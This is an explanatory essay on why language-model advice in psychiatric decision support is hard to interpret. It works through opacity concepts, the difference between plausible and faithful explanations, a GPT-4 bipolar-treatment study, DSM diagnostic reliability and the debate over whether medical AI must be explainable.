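# Inscrutability of Large Language Model Outputs in Clinical and Psychiatric Decision Support

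## What makes a language model's clinical advice inscrutable

Doctors, software companies and patients now put medical questions to large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. The answers often read like notes from a well-informed colleague. Inscrutability, or opacity, is a given person's inability to find out why a system produced a given output, so it depends on who is asking and what they need to know. An engineer may be able to trace something that means nothing to a psychiatrist, who may need to know something that no engineer has looked for. Psychiatry adds uncertainty of its own, because the causes of most mental disorders are poorly understood.

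Suppose a 34-year-old woman tells her psychiatrist that her mood has been low for six weeks. She has lost interest in things, wakes early, feels tired and cannot concentrate. She also remembers two spells, each of four or five days, when she hardly slept and had a great deal of energy. The psychiatrist enters all this into a clinical decision support tool, which is software that makes recommendations about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. The tool uses a language model, and it advises a treatment for bipolar depression instead of an ordinary antidepressant.

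Psychiatrists treat short spells of that kind as possible hypomania, a milder form of mania, and a history of hypomania points towards bipolar disorder, so the advice has some clinical basis. But the psychiatrist who has to decide whether to follow it wants to know where it came from.

### How the text comes about

The software first splits the case description into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers, each of which multiplies the numbers by weights and combines information from different places in the text. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use. Developers set them beforehand by having the model repeatedly predict the next token in a very large body of text, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Further training on example answers and people's ratings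 then shifts the model towards the kind of reply that users want.

At the end of the last layer, every token *i* in the model's vocabulary has a score *z*. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next token.

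Suppose that after the words "I would suggest starting" the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the first token of quetiapine, a drug for bipolar depression, and 0.2 to the first token of sertraline, an ordinary antidepressant. At a temperature of 1, about one run in five would suggest sertraline. Halving the temperature squares the odds between the two drugs, from 3 to 1 up to 9 to 1, and at a temperature of 0 the program always takes the most probable token. If the model gives its reasons after the drug name, it generates them as a continuation of whichever drug it has already named. A low temperature makes the answer more repeatable but no easier to explain.

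The general workings of these models are known, and anyone can print the weights if the developer has published them, but the weights explain very little. What one weight contributes depends on the others and on the text being processed, so there is no row in the file to look up for early waking or bipolar disorder. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, a paper on machine learning in public health, argues that a person who could see all the billions of parameters in DeepMind's network for predicting kidney decline would still be unable to infer how it turns an input into an output. The paper also points out that the network's predictions rest on regularities across a vast number of variables and come with no causal account. A doctor who watches for changes in creatinine, a substance in the blood, relies on a causal account of why it bears on the kidneys. Even a small, readable model could leave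 its users without one.

### Four meanings of "why did it say that?"

The psychiatrist who asks why the tool gave this advice may want any of four things.

- Which facts in the case mattered. Would the advice have changed without the two spells of high energy, or if the patient had been a man of sixty? Anyone with access to the tool can test this by altering the case and running it again, without looking inside.
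- What internal computation ran. Did anything in the model's activity correspond to past hypomania, and did that lead to the choice of drug?
- What in training produced the advice. It could have been a treatment guideline, a mass of forum posts, or raters who preferred cautious answers.
- Whether the advice is medically justified. This is a question about the woman and about the evidence for the treatments, and facts about the model bear on it only indirectly.

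In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) use Anders Søgaard's distinction between inference opacity and training opacity. A model has inference opacity when experts cannot say, on inspection, why it predicts a given output from a given input. It has training opacity when they cannot say how the training data led to its parameters. Hatherley and his co-authors attribute training opacity to learning algorithms, which can be sensitive to tiny changes in the data and even to the order in which the data arrive. They attribute inference opacity to size, since a model has too many parameters for a person to hold in short-term memory. That explanation seems incomplete. A hospital's billing software is also too large to hold in mind, yet programmers can understand it because people wrote it in named parts with separate functions. A language model's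 computation is learned, so researchers have to discover what parts it has, if any.

An answer to one of the four questions can leave the others open, or even make them more pressing. Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, describes a system that Rich Caruana's team developed to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It classed patients with asthma as low risk, although their risk is high, because it had picked up a correlation that was not causal. The team knew that asthma had led the system to this medically wrong output. They could have repaired that error, but they decided against using a neural network because they had no good way of telling what other errors it contained.

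Hatherley and colleagues report that, according to critics of explanation tools, a perfect account of how a model arrived at its output would not show that the output is true. They add that a clinician can partly justify relying on a system by knowing how reliable it is, without knowing how it works.

### Secrecy, missing skills and mismatch

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, and much of the later literature on medical AI uses her list. Hatherley names them as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch.

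Concealment is the simplest cause of inscrutability. A developer keeps the training data or the weights from outsiders, usually to stay ahead of competitors. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) noted that large technology companies had built most of the powerful language models, so outside researchers could only send inputs and see the outputs. In the invented case, the vendor might also withhold the instructions that its software adds to every patient description.

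Technical illiteracy is the user's lack of knowledge about how the model works. A psychiatrist who runs the same case twice and gets two different drug recommendations may mistake the second for a reconsidered opinion, when it is only another random sample. Ten minutes of instruction would correct this misunderstanding.

A language model's advice can remain inscrutable even when the vendor has disclosed everything and the reader is an expert. Burrell attributes this to a mismatch between mathematical optimization in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Clinicians reason about things like sleep, energy and past episodes, but the model's computation need not be organized into those categories. *When is AI "just another innovation"?*, which compares AI with other new practices in health care, observes that it may be difficult to explain in clinically meaningful terms how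 inputs and parameters produce outputs, even when overall performance is strong.

Burrell distinguished these forms of opacity so that each could have its own remedy, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) stresses. Later writers disagree about which remedies work. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* proposes regulation against secrecy and education against illiteracy, and treats the mismatch as inherent in machine learning. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues instead that designers can reduce the mismatch by equipping systems to explain themselves, but that secrecy can be hard to remove and some parties may have reason to keep it. Language models make the prospect of self-explaining systems harder to assess, because they produce explanations of anything on request, in whatever style the reader likes.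 Such an explanation may well help a reader without technical training follow an answer, but it doesn't reduce the mismatch unless it corresponds to the model's computation.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), the philosopher Paul Humphreys had already given a more general definition, with computer simulations in mind. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if, given the nature of that person, knowing them all is impossible. Suppose the vendor's software inserts a page of treatment guidelines before each case. A psychiatrist who does not know this can remove that piece of ordinary opacity by reading the manual. But the many billions of multiplications behind a single answer make the process essentially opaque, because no human being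 could check them one by one.

For Humphreys, which steps are "relevant" depends on the kind of process. His example is a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs and another finds trivial. He also recalls an old dispute over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output in order to trust the reading. Psychiatrists trust a blood lithium level without following the chemistry of the assay because the laboratory calibrates it against samples with known values. If treatment advice could be checked in the same way, much of the model's arithmetic might count as irrelevant. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) restates Humphreys for AI and takes time and cost into account, asking whether the person responsible can follow the steps soon enough to use them. On that reading, a model remains opaque to a psychiatrist with a patient in the room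 if a laboratory needs a month to analyze it. The post adds that human minds are often opaque to one another in the same sense.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, an article mainly about military systems, argue that language models are opaque both in practice and in principle. Opacity in practice is easy to accept, since the models are huge and developers replace them before anyone could finish a full review. The claim of opacity in principle is weaker than it sounds, because the causes Wood and Rebera list for it include unknown mathematics or natural laws, which people could still discover. Their argument therefore does not establish that humans will never be able to understand how a language model works.

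### Explainability, interpretability, plausibility and faithfulness

Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, found that some disciplines treat explainability and interpretability as synonyms while others give each its own meaning. They define explainability as the inverse of opacity in Humphreys's sense. In their definition, explainability is a matter of degree and involves someone explaining something to someone else at some level of detail.

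From here on, explainability means the broad aim of giving people usable reasons for an output, by any method. Interpretability research is the narrower study of a model's internal computations to describe them in human terms. One way to provide explainability is to tell the psychiatrist that the two spells suggest hypomania. A researcher could do interpretability research by finding the internal pattern that accompanies "little need for sleep", removing it and checking whether the recommended drug changes.

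Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. Suppose the tool adds that it chose the drug because of the two spells. A psychiatrist might have written the same sentence, so it is highly plausible. But if the tool would have recommended the same drug with the spells deleted from the case, the sentence is false as an account of how the tool chose the drug, even if the psychiatric reasoning is sound. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation.

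Faithfulness is also much harder to measure. Researchers can ask readers whether an explanation is convincing, but they can't directly observe the model's decision process to check the explanation against it, so they use proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

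### Tools for clinicians and chatbots for patients

The same language model can power both a hospital's decision-support tool and a chatbot on a patient's phone. A psychiatrist using the tool can check its answer against an examination, a medical record and a guideline, but a patient using the chatbot at home usually has nothing to check it against.

*Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models* (Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example of a tool for clinicians. It used GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, so its scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform. The researchers generated 50 written cases of people with bipolar disorder in a depressive episode. Three specialists, each with more than 20 years of practice, ranked the five best and five worst next medications for each case. The model received each case 20 times, with the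 patient's gender and race varied, which gave 1,000 answers. The prompt contained the task, an excerpt from the 2023 treatment guidelines of the US Veterans Administration, and the case. For comparison, the team ran the model without the guidelines and surveyed 27 community clinicians.

| | Specialists' top choice ranked first | Top choice among first five | At least one poor choice among the five |
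|---|---|---|---|
| Model with guidelines | 50.8% | 94.9% | 12.0% |
| Model without guidelines | 23.4% | 90.6% | 10.8% |
| Community clinicians | 23.1% | 58.4% | 22–24% |

Adding the guidelines doubled the model's rate of agreement with the specialists on the first choice. It did not lower the share of answers with a poor or contraindicated drug, although 32 answers without the guidelines contained two such drugs and none with the guidelines did. The specialists agreed poorly among themselves, which makes their choices a weak standard for judging the model. Their pairwise kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, ran from 0.10 to 0.22. The abstract reports no meaningful difference by gender or race, but the results section reports a modest, statistically significant one. The model matched the specialists in 48.4% of answers about Black women and 53.2% of those about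 white men.

Perlis and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and called their approach interpretable. A reader can inspect the guideline text in the prompt, which is useful, but still can't inspect the computation that turned the guideline and the case into a drug name. The team also wrote a version of the prompt that returned a rationale for each drug, but reported no test of whether the rationales were faithful. Every case in the study came with the bipolar diagnosis already made. The woman in the invented case has no such diagnosis, so her psychiatrist depends on a diagnostic step that the study did not examine.

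Two years later, Hatherley and colleagues describe the clinical adoption of medical AI of all kinds as still at an early stage, though growing exponentially since 2018. In psychiatry, decision support that draws on the patient's record is still mostly a future possibility. In *AI and the Future of Psychiatry*, Correll (2026) expects AI to be most immediately useful for taking over burdensome tasks, such as by having an avatar interview the patient at home before the visit, and describes record-linked decision support as something AI might offer. In a conversation published two weeks earlier, *AI as a Task-Replacing Tool for Psychiatric Care* (2026), Correll called for guardrails to stop such systems from guessing.

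The review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* found 14 studies of decision support. Thirteen used written cases, and one used a simulated training exercise. Some newer studies use real patients' data. *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on data from 390 people taking an antidepressant. *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (Li, Zirikly and colleagues, 2026) had models rate severity from doctors' notes. Both are validation studies, which come before use in routine care.

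Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for late-life depression*, report that patients and caregivers increasingly use general-purpose models to get mental health information and to judge when they need professional care. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, a guide for primary care, warn that patients may mistake the output for professional advice and be unable to judge its accuracy. Firm numbers are scarce. *Psychiatrist flags four risks of using AI for mental health advice* (2026) reports that 57% of UK adults in a survey for the insurer Bupa use chatbots instead of booking a doctor's appointment because of time constraints, but this news item takes the figure from another newspaper's account of the company's poll.

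In a British Psychological Society poll, 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists reported a 49% rise over twelve months in the number of patients using AI for support (Newton, 2026, *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*). This figure is based on practitioners' impressions of their own patients. In the same poll, 88% were concerned about the lack of clinical oversight. Clarke, in *Psychologists issue warning over AI chatbots giving 'harmful' mental health advice*, quotes one respondent who worried about not understanding what AI does and "how it comes up with its answers", and a therapist in that position may not have seen the conversation either.

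## Unknown workings of the model and unknown causes of the illness

If the vendor could give the psychiatrist a complete and correct account of how its tool got from the case description to a treatment for bipolar depression, the psychiatrist would learn which details mattered and what the computation did with them. The account would not explain why this woman became depressed, or why the drug helps some patients and not others, because researchers don't know.

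Opacity of mechanism means not knowing how the model computed its advice from a case description. Psychiatrists can also face opacity of causes, which means not knowing what produces a patient's disorder or why a treatment works, even when they don't use a model. Either kind of opacity can occur without the other.

| | Causes known | Causes unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Workings clear** | A rule that lowers a drug dose when the kidneys are weak | A questionnaire cut-off for depression |
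| **Workings opaque** | An image classifier that doctors can check by biopsy | A language model that recommends an antidepressant |

For a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys, doctors often estimate kidney function with a formula that Cockcroft and Gault published in 1976:

clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women

For a 34-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dL, the Cockcroft-Gault formula gives an estimated creatinine clearance of about 75 mL/min. If her creatinine doubles, the estimate halves, and she may need a smaller dose of a drug cleared by the kidneys. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and physiology explains the rule: weak kidneys clear the drug slowly, so it builds up in the blood.

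The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, uses simple arithmetic. It has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3, and clinicians usually treat a total of 10 or more as a sign of possible depression. But they can't tell from a score of 14 what made the person depressed.

Users of a program that sorts photographs of moles can't follow its computation, but a pathologist can check the result by looking for malignant cells in the tissue under a microscope. *Mapping out the philosophical questions of AI and clinical practice*, by Uusitalo, Tuominen and Arstila, contrasts cancer and eye disease, where the data are measurable and doctors agree on the criteria, with mental disorders, where most of the relevant data come from what patients report about themselves. When a language model recommends an antidepressant, clinicians can't follow its computation and have no equivalent of a biopsy to check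 the recommendation.

Illnesses and treatments can be partly understood. A pathologist can identify a melanoma without knowing why this patient developed one and her sister did not. Doctors understand why kidney function affects the dose of lithium, a long-established treatment for bipolar disorder, because the kidneys clear the drug, but researchers have not settled how it steadies mood.

Researchers who build brain implants also face both kinds of opacity. Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2026), in *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology*, reviewed 161 studies of devices that read signals from the body, usually from the brain, and adjust themselves in response. Eight studies described both an algorithm that was hard to interpret and a brain or disorder that was poorly understood. Their examples included obsessive-compulsive disorder and the effects in Parkinson's disease of deep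 brain stimulation, which delivers current through implanted electrodes. Only 14 of the 161 studies used any method for explaining the algorithm's output, and several of those drew on very few patients. One used recordings from a single person to rank the signals that best predicted outcomes in obsessive-compulsive disorder. Most of the algorithms were much smaller than a language model, and most of the studies concerned neurological conditions, so the review is better evidence that the two problems occur together than of how either affects psychiatric advice.

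### Diagnoses made of symptoms

Psychiatrists in many countries diagnose with the American Psychiatric Association's handbook, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM. The fifth edition, DSM-5, appeared in 2013. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Psychiatry* (2010, revised 2025) explains that the manual groups people by symptoms that occur together and take a typical course, and that there is no agreement about the causes of most disorders. Supporters value this approach for communication and prediction. Critics reply that it may put different conditions under one name, as a classification of coughs would.

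For major depression, the manual lists nine symptoms:

- depressed mood
- loss of interest or pleasure
- a change in weight or appetite
- sleeping too little or too much
- visible agitation or slowing
- fatigue
- feelings of worthlessness or guilt
- poor concentration or indecision
- thoughts of death or suicide

A patient needs at least five of the symptoms within the same two weeks, including at least one of the two core symptoms, depressed mood and loss of interest. The woman in the invented case has exactly five: low mood, lost interest, early waking, tiredness and poor concentration. If she slept well, she would fall below the threshold, though little else about her would have changed.

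The number of combinations that qualify follows from the rule. There are 126 ways to choose five symptoms from nine, 84 ways to choose six, 36 to choose seven, 9 to choose eight and 1 to choose all nine:

126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256

Some of these sets must be excluded because they contain neither core symptom. The other seven symptoms form 21 sets of five, 7 sets of six and 1 set of seven, or 29 in all. That leaves 256 − 29 = 227 combinations that satisfy the criteria.

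Two patients with five symptoms each must share at least one, because there are only nine on the list. But the shared symptom might be a change in sleep, with one patient lying awake and the other sleeping twelve hours. Counting the opposite changes in sleep, appetite and movement as separate symptoms raises the number of qualifying combinations from 227 to 945.

Real patients do vary a great deal. In *Depression is not a consistent syndrome*, Fried and Nesse (2015) examined the symptoms of 3,703 outpatients at the start of a large treatment study and found 1,030 different profiles. The total exceeds 227 because they counted finer distinctions than the manual's nine items. Nearly half of the profiles (501) belonged to only one patient each.

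These numbers may make depression look more chaotic than it is. The National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders* describes a later study in which a few symptom combinations were very common and most possible ones were rare. Tobias Spiller, who co-led a study of symptom combinations at Yale, told the Association of American Universities that the checklist approach had made diagnoses more reliable but had also let people with vastly different symptoms share one. Even a very common combination could have several causes, so regular patterns alone would not show what causes depression.

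The DSM also takes little account of a patient's circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Allan Horwitz and Jerome Wakefield that a person who has just lost a job can meet the criteria for depression through ordinary misery. Earlier editions made an exception for recent bereavement, but DSM-5 removed it. Defenders of the change pointed out that stressful events often set off depression, and saw no reason to treat bereavement differently from other such events. Both positions depend on a view about causes, so a list of symptoms isn't enough to choose between them.

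### How often two clinicians agree

The American Psychiatric Association tested its new diagnostic criteria before publishing them. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians independently interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. The researchers used kappa to measure how well the clinicians agreed, where 0 means no better than chance.

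| Diagnosis in adults | Kappa, all sites together | Kappa at individual sites |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site only |

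At a Houston site, clinicians diagnosed major depression in about 36% of patients, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.25. These figures imply that when one clinician made the diagnosis, the other made it only 52% of the time. Agreement on bipolar I disorder, the form with full mania, was much higher at the Mayo Clinic than in San Antonio. The table of adult results has no entry for bipolar II disorder, the form with hypomania, which the woman's two short spells would suggest.

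People disagreed about how bad these results were. The trial team called a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 good and 0.60 to 0.79 very good, and David Kupfer of the DSM-5 project told Psychiatric News (2012) that most diagnoses had good to very good reliability. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter from researchers who had run the field trial for the third edition, objected to the lower standard. They had required 0.7 for good agreement and reached 0.66 overall in the group most like the DSM-5 sample. The DSM-5 team answered that the older trial had fewer than six patients for many diagnoses and gave no margins of error. The DSM-5 clinicians had also seen ordinary patients, often with several disorders at once, and interviewed them in their usual way.

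The style of interview probably matters a good deal. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people went through a scripted interview twice, and kappa for major depression was 0.77. The study covered lifetime depression, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that some of the disagreement came from clinicians asking different questions. A hospital could reduce that part with a better script, but this would not reveal the causes of depression, since two clinicians can agree perfectly on a label that covers several different illnesses.

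### Many causes, at several levels

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells psychologist Paul Meehl's example of an elderly man with some genetic risk of depression who becomes depressed after his wife dies. Both his genes and her death made a difference, because he would only have grieved if his genes had been different and would probably have stayed well if she had lived. Kenneth Kendler and Carol Prescott found that stressful events, especially those involving humiliation, are among the main causes of depression. Nobody knows how to describe humiliation in molecular terms.

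Eric Kandel has argued that psychiatrists should ultimately explain illness in terms of genes and their expression, because experience has to act on the brain somehow. The encyclopedia's entry gives practical reasons to doubt this, since the right level of explanation depends on the question. Social pressures may explain why eating disorders are more common in one population than in another, while brain chemistry may explain why one sister has bulimia and the other does not.

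The philosopher John Campbell recommends a test that works at any level, in which X is a cause of Y if intervening on X would change Y. On this interventionist view, researchers can show that humiliation or a gene contributes to depression without first knowing how it does so.

*Machine learning and its impact on psychiatric nosology* (Starke, Elger and De Clercq, 2023) describes Denny Borsboom's network theory, which treats a mental disorder as a web of symptoms that cause one another, with no hidden illness behind them. In the woman's case, early waking might make her tired, tiredness might ruin her concentration, and failing at work might lower her mood and worsen her sleep. If Borsboom is right, looking for a single brain defect behind depression is a mistake. A model given a patient's symptoms would then have information about some of the causes, although a list of symptoms at one moment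 doesn't show which ones cause the others.

Psychiatry has no agreed way to choose between these accounts. The US National Institute of Mental Health responded to the weaknesses of the DSM by asking researchers to study domains such as negative emotion, and the brain circuits involved, instead of the manual's categories. That programme guides research, but psychiatrists still use the DSM's symptom lists to make diagnoses.

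### Treatments that came before their explanation

In 1949 John Cade reported that lithium calmed guinea pigs, and he guessed that it might do something similar for people. His observation was useful even though there was no good account of what lithium did in the brain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Finding the right psychiatric treatment for a patient is still often a slow process of trial and error, according to Hauser, Skvortsova and colleagues (2022) in *The Digital Mind*.

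The best-known attempt to explain a treatment after it was found to work concerns serotonin, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another. Many antidepressants raise its level between cells, which encouraged the theory that too little serotonin causes depression. In 2022 Joanna Moncrieff and colleagues published an umbrella review, a review of existing reviews, in *Molecular Psychiatry*. They looked at serotonin and its breakdown products in body fluids, at its receptors and transporter, at the transporter gene, and at experiments that lowered people's supply of tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin. They found no consistent evidence that depression is linked to or caused by low serotonin.

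Sameer Jauhar and many co-authors replied in the same journal in 2023, arguing that the review had handled parts of the evidence badly. In their reading, lowering tryptophan does affect people who are vulnerable to depression, and brain imaging suggests a disturbed serotonin system in at least some patients. They also counted the success of serotonin-acting drugs in some patients as evidence that serotonin plays a role in depression.

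That last argument is the weakest, because a drug can relieve a condition without reversing its cause. Aspirin, for example, relieves headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin. For the same reason, Moncrieff's conclusion does not show that antidepressants fail to work, which clinical trials would have to test. The simple deficiency theory looks hard to defend, but serotonin could still play a more complicated role. If a language model justified its choice by writing that the drug corrects a serotonin deficit, tracing every step of the model's computation would not settle that disputed claim about the brain.

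### Explaining and understanding

The German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers thought that psychiatry needed both explanation and understanding, which he contrasted in *General Psychopathology* (1913). Explaining means finding a causal regularity by observing many cases from the outside, such as the effect of a brain infection on memory. Understanding means seeing from the inside how one mental state arises from another, as when a person who has been cheated grows suspicious.

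An understandable connection may not be the real one. Jaspers pointed out that suicides are most frequent in spring, even though it is easy to see how the gloom of autumn might lead to suicide. A language model can similarly write an understandable account of the woman's illness, linking a setback at work to sleepless nights and then to despair. This account may be wrong about her even if it is moving and sensible.

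Later writers disagree about whether a causal explanation in psychiatry has to be understandable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses thought insertion, the experience of having another person's thoughts in one's own mind. Chris Frith imagines researchers finding a strong correlation between these experiences and a surge of dopamine, another chemical messenger. He would not accept this as an explanation, because it doesn't show why dopamine would produce this experience rather than another. Campbell answers that we can't know what causes what without investigating, so a connection may be real however strange it looks. If Campbell is right, a model might pick up a real cause of illness that makes no sense to the psychiatrist.

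Patients also need to understand their illness. *Understanding as a bottleneck for the data-driven approach to psychiatric science* (2023) argues that care will not improve dramatically unless it changes how people make sense of their illness, and that models built from large datasets cannot directly bring about that change. Whether a clinician also has a duty to explain the model to the patient is a separate, ethical question.

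### What a transparent model would reveal

Schopp and colleagues suggest that methods for explaining a model's workings may also give clinicians new insight into disease mechanisms. These methods can do this only by providing ideas about the illness that are worth testing.

Suppose researchers traced the tool's advice and found that it depended on the words about hardly sleeping. If deleting those words changed the recommendation, the words would count as a cause of the output by the interventionist test. To learn whether lost sleep helps to cause mania, researchers would have to change how some patients sleep and compare them with similar patients whose sleep they left alone. Lost sleep might bring on a manic episode or be the first sign of one already under way, and the model could use it in the same way in either case.

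The same limit applies to models that are transparent from the start. Hauser and colleagues describe mechanism-driven models, whose equations imitate processes that researchers believe take place in the brain or in decision-making. One kind measures indecisiveness in obsessive-compulsive disorder by how much information people gather before choosing. Every quantity in such a model has a stated meaning, but that meaning comes from a theory that may be false. Researchers can get evidence about causes by combining the model with an intervention, such as giving a drug that acts on one chemical messenger and checking whether one of these quantities changes.

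Training data add a further difficulty because models often learn from clinicians' recorded diagnoses. Starke and colleagues interviewed 15 German and Swiss experts on machine learning in psychiatry between April 2020 and July 2021. All wanted better classifications, and some hoped that large neural networks would find new groups of patients, but most were sceptical. One said that no change in brain structure is specific to a single psychiatric disorder, and another that researchers feed their algorithms with prior assumptions, so that "the dragon bites its own tail". The sample was small and the interviews predate today's language models, but these models also learn from text in which people have already sorted patients into the usual categories.

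A biopsy can show that a dermatologist mislabelled a photograph of a mole, but most psychiatric labels have no such test. A model trained on many clinicians' diagnoses of depression might average out some of their random disagreements and be more consistent than any one of them, but it could not correct a mistake they all shared. Studies that score a model against specialists' choice of drug, such as Perlis and colleagues', have the same problem.

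The labels also leave things out. *The Phenomenology of Major Depression* warns that clinicians have come to treat the DSM criteria as everything worth knowing about the disorder. If doctors ask only about the nine symptoms, their notes will contain little else, and no method for inspecting a model can recover what the notes omit.

### Checking predictions against what happens

Prediction is possible even when the workings of the model and the causes of the illness are unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dog called Rex, alone in a kitchen with the roast beef. Anyone can predict that Rex will eat the beef without knowing any canine physiology. Similarly, a model might correctly predict which patients will respond to a drug, even if nobody knows why others don't.

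Later events, such as recovery, relapse or readmission to hospital, can show whether a prediction was right. Park and colleagues, for example, could compare each forecast of remission at 12 weeks with the patient's later condition. Hauser and colleagues report on studies that used clinical notes to predict length of stay, readmission and suicide risk. On data kept back from training, the models scored from 0.58 to above 0.80. The score is the probability that a model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The weakest models were barely useful, but the best could help a clinic decide whom to follow up first.

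Outcomes such as remission and hospital admission depend less on judgement than a diagnosis does, but they still involve some. Researchers usually define remission as a low score on a symptom scale, and admission depends on how ill someone is and whether the ward has a bed. Acting on a prediction can also make it harder to check. If a clinic telephones everyone the model marks as likely to relapse, and the calls prevent relapses, the model will appear to have been wrong. *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in Precision Psychiatry* (Doukas, Galanis and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect and suggests keeping some patients outside the intervention for comparison, with ethical safeguards.

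To advise on treatment, a psychiatrist needs to know what difference a drug would make, and a forecast alone doesn't show this. A model may correctly predict that the woman would recover on quetiapine, but she might have recovered just as quickly on another treatment or on none. Randomized trials can measure the difference for groups of patients, because chance decides who receives which treatment, even if nobody knows how the drug acts. There can therefore be good evidence that a treatment works even when the causes are unknown. In psychiatry that evidence is usually about averages, which are little help in predicting which of two patients with the same diagnosis will benefit.

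### When outside evidence supplies understanding

The philosopher Emily Sullivan takes up the relation between the two gaps in "Understanding from Machine Learning Models" (*British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, 2022). She argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about. She considers this a greater obstacle than complexity or hidden workings, although many people assume that an opaque model can't help anyone understand the world.

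Her good case is a network that recognizes melanoma. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to the disease, so the network's success fits what they know and can add to it. Her bad case is a network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its makers took the result as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but very little evidence connected facial structure to orientation in that way, and the network might have been responding to grooming or to how people chose to pose. Both networks were opaque, but other people's research gave much stronger support to the link between moles and melanoma than to the link between facial structure and orientation.

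On this view, a transparent tool that is only weakly linked to an illness can teach its user less about it than an opaque tool that is strongly linked. The depression questionnaire is fully transparent, but it gives no insight into why anyone is depressed.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart have objected that not understanding how a network works limits what people can learn from it. Their objection is persuasive when nobody knows what the model is responding to. For example, dermatologists often lay a ruler beside a mole that worries them, so a classifier trained on their photographs may learn to rely on the ruler. The established science about moles would still be true but irrelevant to the classifier's answers.

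For the woman in the invented case, useful outside evidence would include follow-up studies of how often short spells like hers turn out to be bipolar disorder, and trials comparing the candidate drugs in people with her history. The psychiatrist can read this research without seeing inside the model. The research can support the choice of drug, but it supports the tool's advice only if the tool responded to her history, which can only be established by testing the tool.

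## Arguments over whether clinical advice must be explainable

Suppose a hospital tests the psychiatrist's tool on several thousand past cases and it does well. The psychiatrist then has reason to take its advice seriously, but still can't say how the tool reached it. Writers on medical ethics disagree about whether that matters. Freyer and colleagues collected 44 peer-reviewed papers that took a position on whether medical AI must be explainable. Writers opposed a general requirement in 27 of them and supported one in 17. Only three of the 44 dealt with psychiatry or behavioural health, where doctors have fewer ways of checking an answer.

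### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument against a general requirement in 2019. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, disagree with him but set out his reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Doctors prescribe lithium without knowing how it steadies mood, and they prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain.
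2. They were right to do so, because they had good evidence that the drugs worked.
3. Tests of accuracy can provide equally good evidence about an opaque program.
4. So doctors may rely on a well-tested program that nobody can explain, and a rule against it could deprive patients of the most accurate tool.

A convincing explanation can also lead doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could from women with breast cancer because they believed this would make the disease less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that they were wrong. London therefore wants regulators to limit each program to the tasks on which it has passed tests, much as they approve drugs for particular conditions.

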